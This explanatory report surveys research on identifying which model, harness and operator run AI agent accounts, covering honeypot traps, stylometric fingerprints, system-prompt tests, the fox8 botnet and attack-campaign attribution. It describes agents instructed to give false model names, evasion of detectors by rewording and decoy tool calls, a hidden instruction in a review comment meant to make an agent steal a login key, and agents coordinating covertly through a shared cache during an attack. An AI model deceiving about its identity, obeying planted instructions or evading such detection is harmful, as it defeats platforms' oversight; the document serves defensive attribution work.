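5. Subtract the overall average from the fingerprint and the templates, then choose the template that points in the most similar direction.

Step 5 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average matters because all the agents are writing about the same subject, which makes their texts similar.

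Here is an invented example with two models and only two character sequences:

| | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Similarity to the agent | Similarity after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown agent | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.95 |
| Average of A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | – |

Both models resemble the agent before the subtraction, but afterwards the agent clearly matches A. To add a new model, a defender only has to collect a few of its attacks and compute another template.

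### Results for 15 models

Each model ran in several harnesses and attacked the traps, with a task picked at random from seven types, such as finding weaknesses or gaining access unnoticed. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Evidence | MCP trap (%) | A2A trap (%) | SSH trap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Writing, with familiar tasks and harnesses | 45 | 54 | – |
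| Writing, with an unfamiliar harness | 41 | 51 | – |
| Writing, with an unfamiliar type of task | 36 | 54 | – |
| Name and writing combined | 90–91 | 92 | – |

The combined result depends mostly on declared names, which the method uses whenever one passes the rule. The writing adds only two or three percentage points. An investigator who has only the writing can expect an accuracy of about 36% to 54%. The right model was among the top three in 54% to 78% of runs, so the writing is more useful for narrowing the list than for choosing one model.

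Accuracy also varied a lot between models. The writing alone identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. Sun and colleagues' classifier did much better, but it distinguished only five models, all from different companies. The 15 models here include close relatives, such as two versions of DeepSeek-V4. Runs in which the agent wrote nothing also count as errors here.

The writing was nearly as recognisable in a harness that was not in the classifier's training data, which was not true of the clicks and scrolls. Accuracy on the writing fell by no more than four points, probably because a harness affects what an agent can click much more than how it words a risk assessment.

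These results may somewhat overstate how well the traps work on new models. An automated process designed the traps and revised them after test attacks by five of the same 15 models, so the traps may suit those models especially well.

### Agents with instructions to lie

An operator can easily make an agent declare a false model name. In a separate test on the A2A trap, Pasquini and colleagues told agents never to reveal their model and to give a particular false name when asked. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs.

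| Evidence | No instruction (%) | Instruction to lie (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95 | 8 |
| Writing | 81 | 77 |

The instruction made the names almost useless for identification but barely affected the writing. This is good evidence that an agent's style remains recognizable when its name is hidden. However, the instruction didn't cover style, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an operator told the agents to write differently.

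The 81% and 77% can be compared with each other, because they come from the same models under the same conditions, but not with the 36% to 54% in the main evaluation. The concealment test used six models, one trap and one type of task, and the templates included examples of every model, harness and task in it. The choice of models probably explains little of the difference, because the same six averaged about 53% in the main evaluation, close to the 49% average for all 15. The single type of task may matter more, because all of these agents were trying to gain access, which could have made them more likely to complete the paperwork and leave text to analyse.

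The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it accepted the false names. Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a name only if it belongs to a model with a stored template, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy against agents that gave false names to 79%.

But the fix worked because none of the three false names belonged to a model with a template. An operator who chose the name of a model that has one, such as Grok-4.6, would still defeat the fix. The fix also gives up one of the main advantages of declared names, which is that they can reveal a model nobody has studied. In a small public deployment, the traps identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the researchers had tested.

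### Masked secrets, time limits and parallel calls

The harness has much less influence than the model on what an agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for differences in how harnesses carry out commands. Their fourth trap, a fake system for updating a fleet of computers, uses three of these:

- **Masked secrets.** Some harnesses hide part of a password or access token before the model sees it. The trap leaks several kinds of fake credential. If the agent then tries to log in with a shortened one, its harness must mask that kind. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw mask different kinds, while OpenCode (another open-source harness) and Claude Code mask none.
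- **Time limits.** The trap takes 150 seconds to answer one request. Some harnesses stop the waiting command after a fixed time, and others leave it running and let the model continue. The trap can distinguish these from when the connection closes and when the agent's next request arrives.
- **Parallel calls.** A model may ask for several checks at once. Some harnesses run them together, so the requests overlap, while others wait for each answer before sending the next request.

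Each observation rules out some harnesses. For example, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw mask one kind of token. If that token comes back unmasked, the harness is probably OpenCode or Claude Code, and the time limit can distinguish them.

The method identified the right harness in 92% of runs: 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. Only about half of the correct answers were based on evidence that clearly pointed to one harness. The rest relied on weaker signs that could also have come from the model, such as setting its own time limit or asking for one check at a time. Of the six errors, three came from relying on these weaker signs and three from sessions too short to provide any evidence.

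Pasquini and colleagues wrote the rules before the test, using the source code of about 20 harnesses, so the rules can sometimes identify a harness that has never attacked the trap. But they depend on default settings, which an update or an operator can change. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so the 96% may partly reflect that model's habits.

Identifying the harness can also help identify the model. For example, a site that knows a visitor uses Browser Use could apply a classifier trained on Browser Use sessions and avoid the near-chance results that Lugoloobi and colleagues got from classifiers trained on a different harness. None of these studies tested the two steps together.

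### Tests that need control of the task

Two other methods are more accurate, but they require the investigator to assign the agent's tasks. This makes them much more useful to a customer checking which model a service is really using than to someone investigating a stranger's accounts.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a test for coding agents made up of three small programming tasks, each in two versions. The tasks show whether an agent checks its own work, what it does when a test fails for a temporary reason, and whether it follows the user's instructions when an existing test contradicts them. On the same simple bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests.

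LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with earlier runs by known models. In closed-set tests, where the true model was one of 24 candidates, it was right 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands. In an open-set test, it correctly identified 71% to 76% of samples from known models and mistook 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models for a known model.

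Wang and colleagues collected separate reference runs for each harness and did not test an unknown harness. They point out that *Agent trajectories as programs* found large differences in how the same model works in different harnesses. They also assumed that one model does all the work.

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, identified models from their agents' mistakes instead of their ordinary work. Their method tells an agent to copy an awkward string, such as one containing an invisible character, into a tool call with strict formatting rules. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the researchers found that when two models divide a string differently, it tends to cause errors in only one of them. When a call fails, the agent sees the error message and tries again.

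The first error can't distinguish models that divide text in the same way, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3, but their attempts to repair it can. In one example, the small version kept cutting the string short and failing again, while the large one more often corrected the formatting. AgentTrace estimates how likely each model is to follow one type of repair with another, then chooses the model most likely to produce the whole sequence. With 50 strings, it identified the right one of six models 96.0% of the time, even though the agents were told to claim to be GPT-4o. Using only the first errors, it was right 66.8% of the time.

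All six models date from 2024, and the harness was the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that cleans up strings before they reach the tool could remove some of the errors. A newer model that copies the strings correctly would leave no repairs to analyse.

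## Why the same model does not mean the same operator

Two accounts may have nothing in common except their model, even when the model match is certain. How strongly the match suggests a common operator depends mainly on how popular the model is, because unrelated operators often choose the same popular model.

### What a model match is worth

On a hypothetical platform, operators choose independently among four models, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance that two agents with different operators both run on the most popular model is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Adding the chances for the other three models gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so two such agents run on the same model 30% of the time.

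The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match points to a common operator. It is the probability of the evidence if two accounts have the same operator, divided by its probability if they don't. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. If each operator uses one model throughout, the probability that two accounts both run on a model with share s is s if they have the same operator and s × s if they don't. The ratio is therefore 1/s, which is 2.5 for a model with a 40% share and 100 for a model with a 1% share.

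If one pair of accounts in 1,000 shares an operator, a match on the model that 40% of accounts use raises the chance of a shared operator to about 1 in 400. A match on the model that 1% use raises it to about 1 in 11. Even then, a shared operator is unlikely without other evidence.

These ratios assume a perfect classifier and operators who never mix models. This table relaxes both assumptions:

| Assumptions | Ratio for a 40% model | Ratio for a 1% model |
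|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier, one model per operator | 2.5 | 100 |
| Half of same-operator pairs have separately chosen models | 1.75 | 50.5 |
| Imperfect classifier | 2.3 | 10 |
| Both | 1.7 | 5.6 |

The imperfect classifier correctly identifies 90% of the accounts that run on the model in question and wrongly attributes 2% of other accounts to it. When the model is rare, these false matches can outnumber the correct ones. If 1% of 10,000 accounts run on the model, the classifier correctly labels 90 of those 100. It also gives the same label to 198 of the other 9,900, so more than two thirds of the accounts with that label run on something else.

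When operators mix models, a mismatch is also only weak evidence that two accounts have different operators. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5 under the table's second assumption.

Consistent errors do less harm than scattered ones. If a classifier labelled every Kimi K3 account as Claude, the label would cover both models, and the value of a match would depend on their combined share. The investigator would name the wrong model but could still use the match.

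Each model's share of agent accounts is hard to estimate and differs between communities. If a popular guide recommends an obscure model, that model may be common among the guide's readers. One operator running a thousand accounts on a rare model may also make that model look popular.

### Why different models give similar answers

Accounts can also resemble each other without sharing a model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored the answers for similarity in meaning, and answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 out of a maximum of 1, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

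Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Even answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this is specific to models.

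Replies to the same forum post tend to look alike, whoever runs the accounts. An investigator should therefore compare two suspicious accounts with unrelated accounts that replied to the same posts, rather than with random accounts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The chance that two of these answers picked at random both use a river is about 72% (0.851 × 0.851), so a shared river metaphor is almost no evidence that two accounts have a common model or operator. Most of the rare metaphors came from five models that often offered several at once. If two accounts use the same unusual metaphor, they may therefore share a model, but the metaphor isn't evidence that they share an operator.

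In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured agreement using the same sum as the model-match calculation. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were told to match or differ from an unseen partner.

| Instruction | Copies of one model (%) | Different models (%) | People (%) |
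|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 58 | 37 | 14 |
| Match the partner | 72 | 53 | 31 |
| Differ from the partner | 27 | 9 | 4 |

When they had no reason to match answers, copies of the same model agreed only about 1.6 times as often as different models did. One shared answer to an ordinary question is therefore weak evidence even that two accounts use the same model, so CAPTA searches for questions that separate models unusually well. Giving the models personas based on the human participants lowered agreement.

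### Coordination without a common controller

The second row of that table shows that agents can coordinate without communicating. When models could name any number, they chose the number 1 in only 5.8% of answers, but when their answers had to match, they chose it in 78.8%. An obvious common choice like this is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more than 20 models could use focal points, often as well as people.

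Agents can also develop conventions through contact. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which up to 200 agents, interacting only in pairs, settled on a shared name from as many as 26 options. Critics argued that the agents might have been repeating patterns from their training data. The researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that groups developed preferences even when individual agents started with none. The dispute hardly matters for linking accounts, because agents with unrelated operators could end up using the same word under either explanation.

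In those experiments, the task itself involved a partner. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that weren't told that other agents were present. Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks and a storage space for intermediate results, and the instructions didn't mention that all four shared it. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation. In one run, one agent worked out 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product. Each saved its own number, checked the storage again, read the other's number and submitted 1,326.

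Two researchers built separate versions of the experiment. Both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other when they shared storage, but in no runs when their storage was private.

When the researchers removed an ordinary sentence advising agents to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Moltbook's standard checklist, which repeatedly sends agents back to the site, could similarly encourage coordination between agents whose operators don't know each other.

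In the run described above, the other two agents independently saved different results under the same name, "eighth_term", and one result overwrote the other. The shared name came from the wording of their tasks, but an investigator might mistake a label like that for a sign of common control.

All four agents in each run belonged to the researchers, so this experiment doesn't show that agents with separate operators would coordinate as readily. The same limitation applies to two real cases, both involving OpenAI test agents. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software cache as a message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs another incident, in which agents wrote on a public German wiki and settled on shared formats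 for their notes within a day. An investigator would have been right to infer a common operator in these cases, but wrong to infer that the operator had planned the coordination.

The private-storage result suggests checking whether the accounts could have seen each other's work. Agents with separate operators can coordinate through public posts. But if one account acts on something that appeared only in another account's private messages or memory, a common operator is much more likely, although two operators could be sharing information.

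### What does carry an operator's mark

An operator picks a model from a short list but can write almost anything in a persona file. The 1/s rule applies to these choices too. If only one operator in 10,000 would invent a particular detail, and an operator who invents it uses it in all its accounts, then two accounts sharing that detail give a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favor of a common operator. This holds only if the detail came from the operators and neither account copied it from the other.

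On Moltbook, most of these choices are in SOUL.md and two companion files, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, according to *When Agents Talk*. Outsiders can't read the files, but they can look for their effects:

| Trace | Weak evidence of a common operator | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or instructions | A downloadable template | The same invented biography or unusual rule |
| Tools | A popular add-on | A private tool, or the same rare error |
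| Memory | Knowledge of a public post | A fact that someone told only the other account |
| Goal | Support for a popular token | Repeated efforts to benefit one obscure wallet |
| Links | A well-known website | An obscure site or a personal referral code |

Links and goals are especially useful because a campaign usually has to send people or money somewhere. *When Agents Talk* found a group of about 112 crypto scam posts from 112 accounts. With roughly one post per account, timing methods have little data to use, but links to the same wallet would suggest that the accounts were serving one scheme. Some of the accounts might still belong to victims, because other Moltbook posts tried to trick agents into reposting material.

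### Testing for a shared system prompt

The system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to the model, is usually hidden, but it affects the agent's answers. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, designed a statistical test for companies that suspect someone has stolen their prompt:

1. Send at least 25 questions to the original service, collect three answers to each, and turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the three lists for each question.
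2. Do the same with the suspected copy.
3. Do it again with an unrelated prompt on the same broad subject, as a baseline.
4. For each question, subtract the baseline's similarity to the original from the suspect's similarity to the original.
5. Report a copy if the result is positive for more than half of the questions.

The baseline matters because any two prompts produce similar answers to a factual question. In one set of general-knowledge questions, answers under a reworded copy of the prompt had an average similarity of 0.937 to the original prompt's answers, but answers under an unrelated prompt still scored about 0.846. The evidence is the difference of 0.091 between the two scores.

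Chen and colleagues tried this with four model families and eight sets of questions. The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model family, and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. The test often performed poorly on very short answers. Adding an instruction to use a formal academic tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on one task with short, structured answers, but had almost no effect on the general-knowledge questions.

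When the suspect was a copy, the difference on a single question was positive 78.6% of the time. If the questions are independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would detect more than 99.9% of copies. But the vote could also produce many false matches. A suspect using a third prompt, unrelated to the other two, should resemble the original about as closely as the baseline does. It would therefore be closer to the original than the baseline is on about half of the questions, and the vote would wrongly label it a copy about half of the time.

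Requiring a positive result on 18 of the 25 questions would cut these false matches to about 2% and still detect about 85% of copies, again assuming independence. Chen and colleagues used only one unrelated prompt for each set of questions, and that prompt also served as the baseline, so their results don't show how often the test would falsely match a third, unrelated prompt.

To link two accounts this way, an investigator could treat one as the original and use an unrelated account on the same model as the baseline. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a more direct method, which uses ordinary conversations with two agents to estimate whether they have the same model and system prompt. The investigator doesn't need to know the model or the prompt.

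White and colleagues trained a classifier on conversations under 15 system prompts and tested it on five new ones. In the main test, every pair of agents ran on the same model, so the classifier couldn't tell agents apart by their model. Its AUC was 0.77 with one conversation per agent, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50. With 50 conversations, at one cutoff, it found 76.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 7.3% of pairs with different prompts. At that error rate, comparing one suspect with 1,000 agents that used other prompts would produce about 73 false matches.

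Similar prompts are harder to tell apart. In a separate test with known prompts, a classifier distinguished an original prompt from a short summary of it nearly 99% of the time, but accuracy fell below 80% when the second prompt was a paraphrase. Two operators who adapt the same template could therefore be mistaken for one operator.

The method also worked outside the laboratory, though on an easier question than linking. With 50 conversations per agent, it reached an AUC of 0.927 on five airlines' customer-service chatbots, even after the researchers removed names and travel details. On conversations with suspected scammers, the AUC was 0.96, or 0.81 without repeated messages. Removing those messages makes the test of style fairer, but an investigator would want to keep them because a reused script can reveal an operator. The scammer test also counted two conversations as a match only if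 they came from the same identity, so it would count a correct link between two accounts run by one gang as an error.

### The fox8 botnet

Evidence about a model and evidence about an operator can come from different sources, as an early case shows. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests. Careless operators sometimes let their bots post these refusals. The search covered about seven months and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

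The phrase pointed to ChatGPT but didn't reliably show who ran an account. When Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand, they judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three obscure websites, including fox8.news. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of these sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group the fox8 botnet.

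The three websites shared an IP address and apparently a design theme, and their domains were all registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. They copied their articles from established news outlets and prompted visitors to install suspicious software.

Yang and Menczer had selected the accounts by their links, so they needed other evidence that the accounts belonged together. Each account had about 14 followers within the group on average, with much less variation than is normal on social networks, which suggests that a program assigned the connections. A pair of fox8 accounts was also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Those other accounts were also interested in AI, so a shared interest alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

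Yang and Menczer found these connections only by comparing accounts with one another. Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts one at a time, missed almost all of the botnet's accounts. Besides identifying the model, the refusals give some idea of what the operator had asked it to write. Of 1,205 such tweets from the botnet, 81.3% were refusals to write harmful or hateful content.

The evidence for central control of the accounts is strong, but it doesn't show that the same party owned the websites. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to the three sites, and the accounts also promoted many other crypto projects. The operator may have owned the sites or sold promotion to whoever did.

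## Combining weak signals into groups of accounts

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 bots among 9,112 accounts that had posted a telltale phrase. Without such a clue, an investigator may have to compare every account on a platform with every other, using individually weak signals.

### Why most links can be false

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts. One operator runs 100 of them, and every other account has its own operator. The accounts form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, and the operator's accounts form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950, so only one pair in 10,100 shares an operator.

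Now suppose a test catches 90% of true pairs and wrongly links 0.1% of the others. If it can answer only "link" or "no link", its AUC is 0.95, which sounds excellent. But 0.1% of 50 million is a large number:

| False-link rate | True links | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,455 | 49,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,455 | 4,999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,455 | 500 | 90% |

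The problem gets worse as the platform grows, because ten times as many accounts form about 100 times as many pairs. If the same operator had 100 accounts on a platform of 100,000, the test with a false-link rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about five million false links, and its precision would be below 0.1%.

Linking accounts is much easier when starting from one that the operator is known to control. Of the 9,999 pairs that include this account, 99 are true. The same test finds about 89 of them and adds about ten false links, so its precision rises from 8% to 90%. This works only if the starting account has partners. The test would also link an innocent account to about ten others, all of them unrelated to it.

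### Adding up the evidence

Few signals have a false-link rate as low as 1 in 100,000, but several together might. To combine them, an investigator multiplies the prior odds of a common operator by the likelihood ratio of each signal. Adding the logarithms of these numbers, as CAPTA does, gives the same result. In base 10, each extra point multiplies the odds by ten.

Here is an invented example for two accounts on the platform above:

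| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before any evidence | 1 to 10,000 | −4.0 |
| Same model, which 10% of operators use | 10 | 1.0 |
| Same harness, which 20% of operators use | 5 | 0.7 |
| Overlapping posting times | 20 | 1.3 |
| Links to the same obscure website | 500 | 2.7 |
| **Odds after all the evidence** | **50 to 1** | **1.7** |

Odds of 50 to 1 correspond to a probability of 98%. No single signal would be enough, since even the website alone would leave the odds at 1 to 20. Mismatches have ratios below 1 and therefore negative logarithms, so an investigator who adds up only the matches will overstate the evidence.

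The calculation also assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that a match on one does not make a match on another more likely, either among pairs of accounts that share an operator or among pairs that don't. Shared software often breaks this assumption.

For example, suppose 5% of operators use a hosted agent service that gives every customer the same model, harness, screen size and check-in schedule, and no other operator has any of these four features. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the four ratios gives 160,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But all four matches come from using the same service, so the correct ratio is 20 and the odds are 1 to 500.

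The remedy is to ask what each signal adds to the ones before it:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among pairs that already match on A

Once both accounts are known to use the service, their matching screen size has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence that they share an operator. But suppose only 2% of the service's customers mention a particular charity in their posts, and an operator who mentions it does so in every account. A match on the charity then has a ratio of 50, which raises the odds of a shared operator from 1:500 to 1:10. To estimate such ratios, an investigator needs a comparison group of unrelated accounts that use the same service.

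A longer record of behaviour does little to separate parties that behave alike. *ARCANE* (2026), a framework for recognising cyberattackers, updates its estimate of who is responsible as evidence accumulates over several campaigns. It had difficulty mainly because sophisticated attackers had similar behavioural fingerprints, while attempts at evasion made almost no difference to its accuracy.

### Linking attacks by a common adversary

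*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines three weak signals for a problem very close to account linking. An attacker may target several of a company's AI agents at different times. For example, a coding agent might read a review comment containing a hidden instruction to steal a login key, and minutes later another team's customer-support agent might receive a reworded version. Each agent's security filter receives only one of these attempts, but a gateway that carries all the agents' traffic could detect the resemblance.

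In this problem, sessions take the place of accounts and the attacker takes the place of the operator. The gateway has an important advantage over an outsider linking accounts because it receives the attacker's own messages, while the outsider usually sees only what the agents produce.

The method, called A²FV, compares two sessions through three channels:

- **Structure:** which tools the agent called, in sequences of up to three, whether each call succeeded, and which tool it tried after a failure.
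- **Timing:** the number of calls, the length of the session, the gaps between calls and the amount of data in each.
- **Style:** sequences of three to five characters or bytes in the prompt.

Each channel turns a session into a list of numbers, and A²FV compares the lists by cosine similarity. The pair score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.6 × structure similarity + 0 × timing similarity + 0.4 × style similarity

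If two sessions have a structure similarity of 0.7 and a style similarity of 0.3, their score is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54. This score is neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio. To convert it to a likelihood ratio, an investigator would have to know how often true pairs and false pairs score about 0.54.

Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 on sessions whose attackers they knew, then kept the weights fixed. Timing, which had an AUC of only 0.56 on its own, received no weight. The exact balance between structure and style mattered little, since equal weights gave an AUC of 0.825, slightly better than the 0.818 of the chosen weights.

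### What an AUC of 0.82 means here

The main test used 2,000 artificial sessions. About 70% were ordinary work, 15% were isolated attacks, and 15% (300 sessions) belonged to 24 campaigns, each run by one attacker. The AUC of 0.82 covers only pairs drawn from those 300 sessions, so it measures how well the method separates one attacker's campaign from another's after the ordinary traffic has been removed.

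With the ordinary traffic included, true pairs are rare again, making up 1,728 of the 1,999,000 pairs formed by the 2,000 sessions. Only two of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were true, and five of the top 100. This is far better than random selection, which would find a true pair about once in 1,150 tries, but an analyst working down the list would still find mostly false links.

The groups also matched the campaigns poorly. Park and colleagues scored them with the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each group contains only one campaign and each campaign stays in one group. A²FV scored 0.27 on all sessions and 0.44 on campaign sessions alone, partly because ordinary work also falls into recognisable patterns, which form groups of their own.

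Park and colleagues emphasise that A²FV did much better than leading language models, which had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.51 when asked to group the sessions. But each model received the sessions in 40 separate batches of 50. If the batches were random, only about 2.5% of true pairs were in the same batch, so even a perfect judge would have had an AUC of about 0.51. The comparison shows that splitting up the data prevents linking sessions, but not that language models are bad at it. Park and colleagues note that a model may do better than A²FV when all the sessions fit into one prompt.

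The method's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 under fixed evasion, in which the attacker changed the wording, timing and order of tool calls all at once but couldn't see the resulting scores. The V-measure fell more, from 0.30 to 0.24. In earlier internal runs on a smaller set of 800 sessions, described in an appendix, stronger rewording and decoy tool calls reduced the AUC much further, from about 0.85 without evasion to 0.68. Park and colleagues featured the milder results because other researchers can reproduce them.

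### When style points the wrong way

In the main test, each attacker had one writing style, so the method could have succeeded by recognising styles rather than attackers. Park and colleagues checked this with 120 new sessions in which each attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. In the hardest comparison, pairs from the same attacker differed in style, and pairs from different attackers had the same style.

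The table also includes tests on two sets of sessions from LangGraph, a real agent framework, running in a sandbox. All figures are AUCs:

| Test | Combined score | Structure only | Style only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Crossed styles, sessions written by Qwen | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Crossed styles, sessions written by Gemini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| LangGraph, 120 sessions | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
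| LangGraph, 480 sessions in four job roles | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

Style had an AUC of 0.27 or less, so it usually ranked two different attackers with the same style above one attacker with two styles. Adding style therefore made the score less accurate than structure alone would have been. The same could easily happen with agent accounts that share a model but not an operator.

In the LangGraph tests, style was the better signal and structure was nearly useless. No fixed pair of weights for style and structure works in both cases, and an investigator without known answers to check against can't tell which case applies.

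The type of attack also explains part of the result. The sessions used four families of attack, and AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 when Park and colleagues compared only campaigns from the same family. They take this as evidence that the method recognises more than the type of attack, which is fair because 0.60 is above chance. But much of the 0.82 evidently comes from distinguishing types of attack, which is easier than distinguishing two attackers with the same goal.

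The artificial data is the most serious limitation. Each invented attacker had a fixed writing style, preferred tools and a timing pattern, so the data contained the habits that A²FV measures. Real attackers may be less consistent, and real companies' logs may be incomplete. When Park and colleagues deleted half of the tool events, AUC in the main test fell to 0.76. They recommend a study of real traffic in which investigators identify who was behind each attack using evidence other than style, such as shared infrastructure.

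### How one false link merges two groups

A platform usually needs to know which accounts form a group, and building groups from linked pairs can multiply errors. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same group whenever a chain of links connects them. Suppose Ana runs accounts A1 to A4, and Ben runs B1 to B4. A test links all 12 true pairs but also wrongly links A4 to B1, so 12 of its 13 links are correct, a precision of 92%.

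But the chain rule now puts all eight accounts in one group. A group of eight implies 28 pairs with a common operator, and 16 of these are false, so precision drops to 43%. If Ana and Ben had 100 accounts each, a single false link would imply 10,000 false pairs.

On the platform with 10,000 accounts, a false-link rate of 1 in 1,000 gives each account an average of ten false links. If these links are random, chains of them will connect practically every account into one group. At 1 in 100,000, the operator's group of 100 would gain only about 11 unrelated accounts. In practice, false links are less random because they tend to connect users of the same software, so they can produce a compact group that looks exactly like one operator's.

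*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intruders in cloud services, proposes a merging rule with this weakness. A new session that matches one earlier session well enough joins that session's entire campaign. Campaigns can grow but never split, so a mistaken merger would be permanent and could bring in further sessions. The rule reduces this risk by considering only sessions that share an identity or a credential, which is stronger evidence than similar behaviour. The rule had not been implemented when the paper was published.

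Requiring more than one link can prevent mergers. For example, an account could be allowed to join a group only if it matches at least half of the members. B1 matches only one of Ana's four accounts, so it would stay out.

Density-based clustering uses a similar idea. According to *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025), it forms groups where many accounts are close together and treats accounts in the sparse regions between groups as noise. In a simple version, an account can hold a group together only if at least three others lie within a set distance of it. Suppose a ninth account, X, somewhat resembles A4 and B1 but no others. The chain rule would merge Ana's and Ben's groups through X. Only two accounts are near X, so the density rule leaves it out and the groups stay separate.

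This simple version wouldn't prevent the direct link between A4 and B1, because both have enough neighbours. HDBSCAN, the algorithm that Park and colleagues used, can often handle that case too. It gradually shortens the distance allowed between linked accounts and records where groups split. If Ana's accounts are closer to one another than A4 is to B1, and the same is true of Ben's, the false link breaks first and leaves two groups.

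Leaving out doubtful accounts means missing some that do belong to the group, especially quiet ones. Park and colleagues set the minimum group size to three, so an operator with only two accounts would never appear. A dense group may also consist of accounts run by unrelated people who left their agents on the default settings. It therefore helps to check each group against evidence that wasn't used to form it, as Yang and Menczer did with the fox8 bots' followers.

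### Acting on an uncertain group

The more an action would harm an innocent account, the more certain a platform needs to be before taking it. If banning an innocent account does nine times as much harm as leaving a guilty one alone, a ban makes sense only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If temporarily limiting an innocent account's posts does only as much harm as leaving a guilty one alone, the threshold falls to 50%. A platform could also limit the group as a whole, such as by making 50 suspected accounts share the posting allowance of five. A common operator isn't proof of wrongdoing, however. For example, Moltbook's creator ran test agents.

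Park and colleagues advise against using their scores to block anyone automatically. They suggest filtering sessions first, then showing an analyst the most suspicious groups, along with typical sessions and the channels that contributed to each score. Filtering matters because the test with a false-link rate of 1 in 1,000 produced 54,445 links, which would take about 2,700 hours to check at three minutes each.

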